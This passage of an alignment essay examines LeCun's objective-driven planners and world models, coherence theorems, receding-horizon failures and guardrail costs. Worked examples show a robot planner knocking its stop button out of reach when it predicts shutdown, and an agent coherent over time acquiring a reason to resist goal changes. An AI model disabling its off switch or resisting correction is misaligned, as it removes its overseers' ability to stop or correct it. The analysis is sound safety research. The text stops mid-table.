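An agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1, a network called the policy maps the state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. In Mode-2, the agent plans as in the block example, except that it adds up the cost of every predicted state, so the states along the way also affect its choice. The total cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$, where $s[t]$ is the state predicted for step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

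The agent has only one world model, and planning occupies it, so the agent can plan for only one task at a time. To ease this limit, LeCun proposes that the agent solve a problem by deliberate planning (Mode-2) and then train a policy until its output is close to the action the planner found. The policy is amortized, since the agent plans once and reuses the result. It can choose actions without the planner or give the planner a good starting point. Human drivers learn in a roughly similar way, thinking about each movement at first and later changing gear without noticing.

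LeCun's design is closer than DINO-WM to the classical formula in how it handles uncertainty. Its world model has variables for whatever the agent cannot know, such as what another driver will do. Sampling these variables produces several possible futures for the same plan. The planner can then minimize the average cost across these futures, as an expected-utility maximizer would, or penalize plans whose cost varies a lot.

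The slides for LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, simplify the objective into a task cost, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail costs, which the planner applies to the whole predicted path. Suppose that a cup stands at (4, 2) on the robot's table. Plan B pushes the block straight through that point, but the task cost ignores the collision, so B costs only 1 and beats plan A, which costs 9. Adding a guardrail cost of 10 for any state in which the block touches the cup raises B's cost to 11, so A wins. A guardrail cost of 5 would not be enough, because B would then cost 6 and the robot would still push the block into the cup. LeCun describes guardrails as terms that "ensure safety", but whether they do depends partly on how large their costs are.

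The same slides advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favor of model predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

### What built systems do when they act

Several working systems follow the planning part of this design closely. DINO-WM runs the loop described above, usually with CEM as its search method.

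*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the approach to real robots. Its encoder learned from video, including over a million hours from the internet, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The researchers froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on about 62 hours of robot-arm video, mostly in clips of three or four seconds. They trained it on single steps and on sequences where it had to continue from its own predictions, which reduces the build-up of errors. The survey reports that the model could plan movements for physical arms without rewards or task-specific training.

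*LeWorldModel* (2026) also plans by search. The main difference is that it trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, while the other two systems use an encoder that is already trained.

TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated bodies and robots, searches with its world model over a short horizon, while a learned policy helps propose actions and a learned critic estimates what will follow after the horizon. Unlike the goal-image planners, it depends on rewards during training, which affect what its latent state contains. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on their recordings without rewards, it failed every trial on the maze, the door task, a reaching task and the T-shaped block, which they attributed to poor latent representations. This doesn't show that TD-MPC2 plans badly, because they had removed the signal it was designed to learn from.

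Dreamer 4, from Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, uses its world model during training to generate imagined experience, from which a policy learns by reinforcement learning. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this learning from imagination and distinguish it from planning with a model, in which the agent consults the model for each decision. They point out that the trained policy may no longer use the world model, although it can keep biases it learned from the imagined experience.

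| System | Searches when acting | Learned critic | Learned policy | Uses rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Yes | No | No | No |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | No | No | No |
| LeWorldModel | Yes | No | No | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to help the search | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | Not needed | Yes, to train the policy | Yes, chooses the actions | Yes |

The first three systems are objective-driven agents in the full sense, and the goal image and distance formula show what they are trying to achieve. For TD-MPC2, one also has to look at the critic, whose estimates are learned rather than written by hand. Dreamer 4 has an explicit objective during training, but an agent that acts from its policy alone doesn't minimize anything at run time, so Turner's argument about reward is relevant again.

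An agent may be objective-driven for some of its actions and not for others, even within the same task. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, expect a single deployed agent to react quickly most of the time and to simulate several steps ahead when it has to compare plans, which is close to LeCun's two modes.

One reason to add a policy is speed. In a timing test by Zhou and colleagues, the planner took 53 seconds to choose a plan, which is acceptable in a paused simulation but too slow for a busy road.

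### What the working systems leave out

The goal-image planners implement only part of the 2022 design, though they share its vocabulary. They have perception, a world model, a search procedure and one cost. The goal image defines DINO-WM's entire objective. DINO-WM has no intrinsic cost to account for the agent's battery, its condition or the people nearby, and it has no guardrail costs. Its memory holds at most a few recent frames.

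It also has no configurator. Instead, people choose the goal image, the horizon and the number of samples, and each new goal image replaces the old objective. LeCun left open the hardest part of the configurator, which is how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Zhou and colleagues also leave hierarchical planning, in which a high-level plan sets targets for a low-level one, to future work.

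These omissions make the present systems easier to analyze and probably less worrying, but they also limit what experiments on them can show about LeCun's full proposal. An agent that acts to match one goal image and then waits for the next has almost nothing to protect between tasks. The classical arguments could apply to a permanent intrinsic cost, a critic that looks far ahead, or a configurator that picks its own subgoals, but none of the three goal-image planners has any of these.

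## Whether a written objective settles the coherence debate

Engineers write down an objective-driven agent's objective, and DINO-WM's fits on one line. Some classical theorists had no such agent to examine, so they used coherence theorems to argue indirectly that a capable agent would at least act as though it had a utility function. Alignment researchers have disputed that argument for years. A written objective does not by itself settle the dispute, because an objective-driven agent makes one plan after another and need not pursue any overall goal across them.

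### From preferences to a utility function

The best-known result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles that give each outcome some probability. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
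- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries just as the agent does. Only its zero point and its unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

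The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms, but money pumps are supposed to. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* adapts an example from Omohundro in which a traveler prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. After three rides the traveler is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. Staying put would have been better, so the traveler's strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

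An agent that violates independence can also lose money, though the money pump is less obvious. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing is worth 0, the first requires $U(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{M})$ and the second requires $0.45\,U(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,U(1\text{M})$. Doubling the second inequality gives $0.9\,U(5\text{M}) > U(1\text{M})$, which contradicts the first.

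To show how this can lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a game with a switch that starts at A, for the $1 million, and can be moved to B, for the gamble on $5 million. The player gets the chosen option only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. After the coin lands tails, A would give a certain $1 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

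Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities, though he stated explicitly that this proves nothing about numbers in the agent's head. Arbital's page extends the claim to advanced AI. It argues that strong, general optimization should remove wasteful behavior whenever a better alternative takes little computation to find, whether the agent notices the waste itself, training penalizes it, or the programmers fix it. The page concludes that people should not expect to predict a specific incoherence in a very capable agent. It allows exceptions, including agents whose power comes from running a fixed algorithm on enormous amounts of computing power.

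### What the theorems leave open

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out how little "behaves like a utility maximizer" rules out. Take any policy at all. As Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed, one can define a utility function over histories that gives 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

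Any policy perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards exactly those twitches. Shah concluded that the familiar dangers come from goal-directed agents and explicit reward maximizers, and that coherence alone doesn't make an AI either one.

The replies mostly accept the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. The goal "get the cup onto the shelf" is short and predicts what a robot will do when someone moves the shelf, whereas a utility function that lists the robot's every twitch is as long as the list of twitches and predicts nothing new.

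AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker version of the classical claim, that coherence arguments imply a pressure toward goal-directed behavior but don't prove it will arise. A companion page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that this pressure applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. That seems right to me, so we need some other reason to think an AI cares about outcomes, such as its having been trained on long tasks. Shah left open the possibility that people are especially likely to build goal-directed agents, and LeCun's proposal is a good example of people intending to.

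Alignment researchers often claimed that coherence theorems show an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem has this conclusion. The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a bicycle, and still has none when a spare string is added to the violin. The agent is not indifferent, since an indifferent agent would take the violin with the string. Because it prefers neither item, it might swap the violin and string for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the violin alone, losing the string.

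But the agent can avoid this loss without completing its preferences. It needs only to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. It would then accept the bicycle and keep it. (Gaps of this kind also interest people who want an agent with no preference about whether someone shuts it down.)

Some readers replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict. Yudkowsky had conceded in a footnote that his own examples were "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and had pointed to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual one. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, described a game in which the player may refuse to play or pick any of infinitely many numbers. Refusing is not dominated, but no expected-utility maximizer would refuse, because some number always carries a small enough risk. This example relies largely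 on the infinite set of options, whereas a planner comparing a few hundred action sequences has only finitely many.

Philosophers have also questioned expected utility as an ideal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this ideal among four theses of a "preferentist" approach that it argues alignment research should move beyond. Another is that people's behavior approximately maximizes the satisfaction of their preferences. The criticism matters for what engineers should put into a cost function, but a planner will minimize whatever they put there, rational or not.

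### What a written cost changes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways of setting up expected utility theory. One derives a utility function from preferences, and the other starts with a utility function and uses it to determine what to prefer. The coherence theorems take the first approach because they were meant to apply to people, whose utility functions nobody can look up. An objective-driven agent fits the second approach, since its engineers write the cost function that determines its preferences among plans.

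A written objective makes much of the dispute irrelevant. Any two costs are either equal or one is lower, so the ranking of plans is complete and transitive, and no money-pump argument is needed to establish this. A preference gap like the one between the violin and the bicycle cannot arise in such a search unless the designer builds it in, for instance by keeping two costs separate and never adding them. Shah's construction still works, but there is no need to invent a function that fits the planner's behavior when the real one existed before the robot moved. Shah had also set explicit reward maximizers aside as a dangerous category, and an objective-driven agent is close to being one by definition.

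A written cost still doesn't guarantee that an agent maximizes expected utility, even within one decision. LeCun's option of penalizing plans whose cost varies across possible futures can prevent it. Suppose the planner scores a plan by its average cost plus the variance of that cost, and two futures are equally likely.

| Plan | Cost in future 1 | Cost in future 2 | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
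| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The planner takes X even though Y dominates it by the planner's own cost, never costing more and costing less half the time. A designer can make the planner cautious without this defect by squaring each cost before averaging. X then scores 16 and Y scores 8, so the planner takes Y. It is still cautious, because it would prefer a certain cost of 2.5, which scores 6.25, to Y, which has a lower average cost of 2.

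This problem is easy to avoid once noticed. A planner that minimizes average cost satisfies the axioms in each decision, to the extent that its search finds the minimum. The harder problems come from the receding horizon.

### A robot that never lifts the cup

Suppose a robot's task is to lift a cup off a table. Its planner looks $H = 5$ steps ahead using a perfect world model. A plan gets a penalty of 1 if the cup is still on the table at step 5 and 0 if it is in the air. It also gets a penalty of 0.1 for each step the robot holds the cup, which is a reasonable way to account for effort.

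| Plan | Distance from "cup lifted" at step 5 | Steps spent holding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at step 1 and hold | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Lift at step 3 and hold | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Lift at step 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Never lift | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to wait for four steps and then lift. The robot executes the first action, which is to wait, and takes a new picture. The cup is still on the table and the end of the new plan is again five steps away, so the best plan is the same. The robot never lifts the cup. A longer horizon doesn't help, and neither does executing two, three or four actions before replanning. If the robot executes all five, it lifts the cup at step 5 but puts it down at step 6, because the best way to have the cup in the air at step 10 is to lift it again at step 10.

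Each plan is optimal, but the robot's behavior is not, even by its own cost function. Over any five steps, waiting has a cost of 1, while lifting the cup immediately and holding it has a cost of 0.5. The robot therefore incurs twice the necessary cost for as long as it runs, even though no one is exploiting it with a money pump. An observer inferring its goal from its behavior would reasonably conclude that it was supposed to leave the cup on the table. Shah's construction would produce a utility function that fits this behavior but is unrelated to the objective the engineers wrote.

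Control engineers know that a controller that keeps replanning over a finite horizon can fail to minimize its long-run cost. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn et al., 2022) analyzes a small example from earlier work. A system starts in a waiting state, where each step costs 1 whether it stays or leaves. Once it has left, it alternates between a free step and a step that costs 1.5. Leaving is better in the long run because the alternation averages 0.75 per step. But with a horizon of three, leaving at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, while waiting one step first costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because that plan ends just before the expensive step. So the controller waits, replans and waits again, forever. The same happens at every longer odd horizon, while at even horizons it leaves immediately.

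*Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) describes another controller that stays where it is and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, although it keeps planning to move to a lower-cost path. These controllers use known equations instead of learned world models, so bad predictions cannot explain the failure.

The repairs all change the objective or the horizon. Engineers usually add a cost or a constraint at the end of the plan, but Schwenkel and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the best long-run behavior beforehand and redoing the design whenever the cost function changes. That is inconvenient for an agent that gets a new goal image every few minutes. They instead give later steps linearly smaller weights. With a horizon of three, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so leaving costs 1.5 and waiting costs about 1.67,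 and the controller leaves. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the long-run average cost approaches the best possible as the horizon grows.

Linear weights would not help the cup robot, however, because its goal counts only at the last step, which gets the smallest weight. Adding up the distance at every step, as LeCun's 2022 design does, would help. The total cost would still be 0.5 for lifting at once, but 4.1 for lifting at step 5. A fixed deadline would also work, because the horizon would shrink one step at a time, from five to one, until the robot had no time left to wait.

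DINO-WM's cost function has no penalty for holding an object. Lifting early and lifting late both score 0, so the objective favors neither. Replanning helped in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, as one would expect when no such penalty rewards delay. The danger arises when someone adds a sensible-looking penalty for effort, wear or risk to a cost function that otherwise depends only on the final state.

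### Paying to go back and forth

The cup robot has one objective throughout, but an objective can change, as it does whenever a user supplies a new goal image. Suppose a robot stands in room A with ten coins, and going through the door to room B costs one coin each way. A plan's penalty is 0.1 for each coin spent, plus 1 if the robot ends in the wrong room.

When the goal is room B, staying costs 1 and crossing costs 0.1, so the robot crosses. Someone then changes the goal to room A, and it crosses back for the same reason. After five round trips the robot is in room A with no coins. If it had never moved, it would be in the same room with ten coins. This looks just like the taxi rides, and anyone who controls the goal and collects the toll can take all the robot's coins. But none of its plans contained a cycle, and each was based on a consistent ranking of the options.

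This robot may not have done anything wrong. AI Impacts gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly out and pays again to fly home. The airline could claim to have money pumped the traveler, but the traveler wanted the trip. Similarly, the robot's coins were well spent if it was carrying medicine to room B and returning for more, but wasted if a prankster was switching its goal. The movements and costs are identical in both cases, so the written cost can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an objective that covers the whole sequence of goals, and nobody has written that objective down.

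Arbital's page predicts that optimization would remove the waste, but it allows an exception for optimization that is strong enough to produce a very capable agent yet leaves a particular incoherence in place. The goal-image planners may fit this description. Their world models are trained only to predict accurately, so a model that perfectly predicts the loss of each coin gets the best possible score, and nothing in that training penalizes wasting ten coins. The search doesn't correct for the waste either, because each search starts from the coins that are left and, with a memory of a few frames at most, the agent can't follow a rule about what it gave up earlier. The designers may notice and fix the problem, which Arbital's page mentions as one route. Systems such as TD-MPC2, which learn from rewards over time, face more direct pressure to avoid such waste.

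Making the robot coherent over time is also not clearly an improvement. If it judged the whole future by the goal of being in room B, it would stop wasting coins on the way back, but it would also have a reason to keep its operators from changing the goal. An agent that accepts new goals whenever its operators supply them will look inconsistent across those goals. It seems better to control who can set the goal than to remove the inconsistency.

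For a single plan, the written cost meets the first of the six conditions, apart from any terms that a learned critic adds. The second condition, a fixed objective, holds during each search, but the objective may change before the next one. This is enough for edge instantiation. The arguments about staying on and resisting correction need an objective that lasts across searches, which something outside the planner could supply, such as a program that keeps setting goals in pursuit of a larger one. In that case, the larger goal is the objective to examine, and it may not be written anywhere.

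## What the world model must represent before the arguments apply

An objective-driven agent compares plans by their predicted results. If its world model predicts the same result whether or not someone switches the agent off, the agent predicts no benefit from stopping people from using the off switch. Whether the agent meets condition 3, that its model includes itself, its operators and its off switch, therefore depends on what the world model has learned to predict.

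Suppose the block-pushing robot has three steps to move a block from (0, 0) to (6, 3), and an operator stands nearby with a stop button on the table. Three pushes of (2, 1) bring the block to the goal, at a cost of 0. The robot could instead spend its first step knocking the button out of reach, but the two remaining pushes would leave the block at (4, 2), at a cost of 2² + 1² = 5. If its world model covers only blocks, the robot uses all three steps to push the block.

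Suppose the model also predicts that the operator will press the button after the first step with probability one half, and that pushes do nothing from then on. In half of the predicted futures the block stays at (2, 1), at a cost of 4² + 2² = 20, so three pushes now cost 10 on average. The robot therefore knocks the button away, even though its cost function hasn't changed. It would do so whenever the probability of a press is above one quarter. A planner like DINO-WM's, which predicts a single future, would do so only if that future included the press.

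### Four levels of content

World models can be sorted by how much of this story they contain.

| Level | The model predicts | The planner can deliberately | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical objects | Where the block will go | Rearrange objects | DINO-WM |
| 2. The agent's own body | Joint positions, battery, damage | Recharge, avoid damage | V-JEPA 2-AC and TD-MPC2, for position and movement |
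| 3. People who react | Someone stepping back or reaching for a button | Get help, avoid or mislead people | Driving models, social simulations |
| 4. The agent's cost, code and off switch | What the agent will do after someone changes or stops it | Protect or alter them | None of the goal-image planners |

The levels need not be learned in strict order. A robot whose training recordings show batteries running down could learn to protect its power supply at level 2, without any model of people or code. Anticipating use of the stop button requires a model of the operator and one part of level 4, the link between the button and the motors. A model could learn that link, an ordinary physical regularity, from recordings that include shutdowns. Predicting the effect of a change to the cost function is harder, because the model must predict what the planner will choose.

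Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) formalize this last distinction in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. One model predicts observations from actions, another predicts the agent's actions from its observations, and a third predicts the whole interaction. They show that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for predicting the agent's actions. The planners described so far use models of the first kind, which take actions as inputs and do not need to predict them.

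The placements in the table are inferences from training data and tasks, since a latent state of thousands of numbers may represent things that nobody intended. DINO-WM's maze and block tasks involve no people, battery or off switch, although the model must track the ball or pusher it controls. V-JEPA 2 is harder to place. Its encoder learned from internet video that must show many people, so its latent states may well represent a person. But its action-conditioned predictor learned only from short clips of a robot arm, which gave it little chance to learn how people respond to the arm.

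Even the lower levels are fragile. Tech Times (2026) reported results from *stable-worldmodel*, a benchmark by Lucas Maes and colleagues, in which one model succeeded in about 50.8% of its attempts to push the T-shaped block. Its success rate fell to about 12% when the researchers changed the agent's color and to about 6% when they changed the background color. These figures come from a preprint, but they suggest that the model had learned more about colors than about objects' positions.

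Levels 3 and 4 are more likely in other settings. Chu and colleagues distinguish world models of physical, digital, social and scientific environments. Social world models have to predict beliefs, goals and norms. Digital ones cover web pages, software tools and program behavior, and an agent that acts on computers may come across its own code, logs or stop command as ordinary files and processes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also treats language models as implicit world models. Their training text already covers operators and off switches, so a planner that used one for its predictions could reach level 4 without any recordings of its own shutdowns.

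### When training recovers the true state

The latent state may not represent something correctly even if it appears in the training data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) works out when the representation is correct for LeJEPA, a method of training an encoder. LeJEPA pushes the encoder to give similar latent states to two views of the same scene, such as nearby video frames. It also pushes the overall distribution of latent states towards a Gaussian, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same state.

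Klindt and colleagues describe the world by a list $z$ of true variables, such as positions and angles, which a camera scrambles into pixels. They make three assumptions:

1. The variables are independent, and each changes without influence from the others.
2. The variables have the same overall distribution in both views.
3. The random part of each change doesn't depend on the variable's current value.

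In their main case the variables are also Gaussian, and the second view $z'$ follows from the first by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two views are. They proved that an encoder that fully meets both training objectives recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that distortion makes the two views less alike. The undistorted part of the encoder's output has a correlation of $\rho$ between views, a quadratic part only $\rho^2$ and a cubic part $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73, so training favors no distortion at all. They also proved a converse, that within this class of worlds only Gaussian variables give the guarantee.

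Their planning theorem builds on this result. If the encoder has recovered the variables up to rotation, and rotation leaves the cost unchanged, then planning in the latent space gives the same actions and minimal cost as planning with the true variables. Distance to a goal is one such cost. The points (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 5 apart, and rotating both together leaves them 5 apart. However, the theorem assumes correct transitions, and Klindt and colleagues note that a model must still learn how actions change the state.

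They tested the theory on pixel images of a simulated two-joint arm, whose true state was just two angles. They measured recovery by R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. When they sampled the angles evenly from a Gaussian, R² rose with the similarity of the paired frames, from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.99$. They then trained the encoder on 10,000 episodes from a policy that had learned to reach targets. The total R² for predicting the latent state from the true angles never exceeded 0.50, and was negative when the paired frames were four or fewer steps apart.

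Results were more mixed when predicting each angle from the latent state. With frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for the first joint and 0.78 for the second. With adjacent frames it was 0.71 and −0.03, so the encoder had effectively lost the second joint's angle. The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, so the test can't separate their effects. But plans made with this encoder did worse than plans made with the true angles, while the evenly trained encoder did about as well as the true angles over 30 pairs of starts and goals.

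The theorem offers little assurance about the higher levels. A person who steps back when the arm approaches violates the first assumption, because the person's position depends on the arm's. An off switch has only two positions, so its state isn't Gaussian. An encoder might still represent both. But in another test, Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer dimensions than the world's eight variables, and it recovered as many variables as it had room for and represented the rest poorly. Which variables it keeps is an open question, so an encoder might represent the block perfectly and the operator hardly at all.

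### What a capable agent must have learned

Some agents have no separate world model, such as a robot that acts from a learned policy alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the lack of an explicit model does not by itself mean an agent fails condition 3.

They consider an agent that receives goals made of subgoals in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charging station. The number of subgoals is the depth $n$. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then an outsider who can only pose goals and watch the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

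$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof shows how to infer the probability of an outcome from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose a gripper's grasp succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent must choose between two goals over ten attempts: succeed at most $r$ times, or succeed more than $r$ times. Its first action signals its choice. The second goal is more likely to be achieved at $r = 6$, and the first at $r = 7$, so a perfect agent switches between them. An observer can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, without looking inside the agent. More attempts narrow the range.

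Richens and colleagues also tried the method on small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that broke the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. The average error still fell as the depth of the goals the agents could manage increased.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent's world model represents shutdown accurately. It assumes a finite world with constant rules, which the agent observes fully and in which every state is reachable from every other. The proof needs the last assumption so that the agent can return to the same state and try again, and a shutdown that the agent can't undo violates it. If the operators restart the robot every morning, the assumption may hold, but the bound is weak for rare events. With $n = 51$ and no failures, the allowed error is 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for one with probability 0.01.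 An agent could therefore behave perfectly on all those goals and still treat a shutdown that happens one time in a hundred as impossible.

Richens and colleagues showed in a second theorem that agents that care only about the immediate next state need no world model. Later work extends their first theorem but leaves this gap open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and don't see everything, but still assumes a finite world with no dead ends. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent is competent at every goal, and that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that its tasks don't involve. The paper therefore checks an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

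A robot without an explicit world model must have information about interruptions encoded in its policy if it regularly finishes its work despite frequent interruptions, but it may not if it trained undisturbed. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. It is easier to check whether an explicit world model represents interruptions, since engineers can give it a scene with someone reaching for the button and see what it predicts.

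### An agent inside its own world

Training on more data does not by itself put the agent in its world model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, pressing buttons and watching the screen to find the best sequence of presses. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

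Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one. Their standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which weighs every computable environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as an agent whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite.

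Like Alexei, the planner in an objective-driven agent feeds action sequences into its model and picks one, as if the choice came from outside the modeled world. The robot could plan to knock the button away because its model included an event after which pushes have no effect. But the model couldn't represent an event after which the robot keeps acting but chooses differently, which is what happens when someone edits its code or cost function. Such a planner would predict no harm from a threat to its code and no benefit from improving it, so Omohundro's arguments about self-improvement and goal preservation don't apply to it.

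The robot that never lifted the cup has a smaller gap of this kind, because its model doesn't represent that the robot will replan before it reaches the lifting step.

Building a world model that includes the agent itself is difficult even in theory. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its model of itself predicts with certainty that it will take the $5. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, so the agent can't compare the two options. Demski and Garrabrant also show that an agent that reasons by proof can convince itself to take the $5. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions it fails to learn an environment that repeats each action back to it, though they note that the agent might never produce those sequences. A planner avoids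 these problems by treating its actions as free inputs, which is one reason engineers are likely to keep designing planners that way.

### Harm without a model of the operator

An agent that doesn't model its operator has no reason to deceive or resist anyone, but it can still hurt people. If a robot's latent state is the same with or without a hand on the table, the planner will send the arm through the hand whenever that is the shortest path. A guardrail cost against touching people won't help, because the planner calculates that cost from the same predicted states. Planners also tend to find plans that exploit prediction errors, which makes such accidents more likely than chance would suggest.

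A robot can also disable its off switch by accident. The most efficient route for a heavy box might end in front of the stop button, and an operator who needs the button then is no better off than if the robot had meant to block it. If the operator moves the button, a robot that doesn't model the button being pressed will block it again only by coincidence, whereas the robot in the opening example will try to disable it in its new place. A stronger search will find more ways to do so.

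The obvious way to prevent the accidents is to train on recordings that include people, which raises the model's level. Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals require an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment together, so that someone can check a plan before the agent acts on it. But a model that can predict where a person's hand will be can also predict that person reaching for the button.

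Designers could try to teach the world model about people but not about being stopped, by training it on many recordings of people and leaving out any in which someone stops the robot. The planner would then steer around the operator and treat the button like any other object on the table. But a robot that can't predict being stopped also can't plan for it, and may be holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap when the power goes off.

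## How a cost function and its guardrails fail under optimization

Suppose that a robot's world model includes everything relevant, people and off switches too, and that its predictions are correct. The planner will then find plans that really do have a low cost. They can still be harmful if the cost function leaves out something its designers care about or measures it badly. (Errors in the predictions are a separate problem, and strong search makes that one worse too.)

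### LeCun's claim of safety by design

LeCun believes that an explicit objective makes agents safer than language models. In the slides for his 2024 lecture, he calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" and says this should be achieved "By design, not by fine-tuning". He applies guardrails, which he calls "Immutable objective terms", at every level of a hierarchical plan. His example is a trip from New York University to Paris, where guardrails would apply to both the high-level plan of getting to the airport and the low-level plan of finding a taxi.

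According to the slides, language models can't offer this kind of control. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. A planner, by contrast, calculates the guardrail cost of every plan it considers, however the task is worded.

This is an advantage, but it guarantees only that the guardrail affects the choice of plan. As with the cup on the robot's table, the agent can still choose a harmful plan if the penalty is too small.

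### Soft and hard guardrails

A soft guardrail like this multiplies a plan's harm by a weight and adds the result to the task cost. A hard guardrail rejects every plan whose harm exceeds a limit, and the planner chooses the best remaining plan. Both need a number for harm. For anything subtler than a collision, that number would probably come from a neural network trained on examples labeled by people.

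Say a kitchen robot has to put a pot of hot soup on the table, and its network learned about harm from recordings of robots bumping into people. The planner considers three plans:

- Plan A leaves the pot on the counter. It ends 0.30 from the goal and has a harm score of 0.
- Plan B reaches past the cook and bumps her elbow. It ends 0.05 from the goal, with a harm score of 0.02.
- Plan C puts the pot at the edge of the table, where a toddler can pull it down. It ends 0.02 from the goal, and its harm score is only 0.001 because the robot doesn't bump into anyone.

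The world model correctly predicts where the pot and the toddler will be, so the error is entirely in the harm score. The total cost is the distance plus the weight times the harm score.

| Plan | Total at weight 10 | Total at weight 20 | Total at weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

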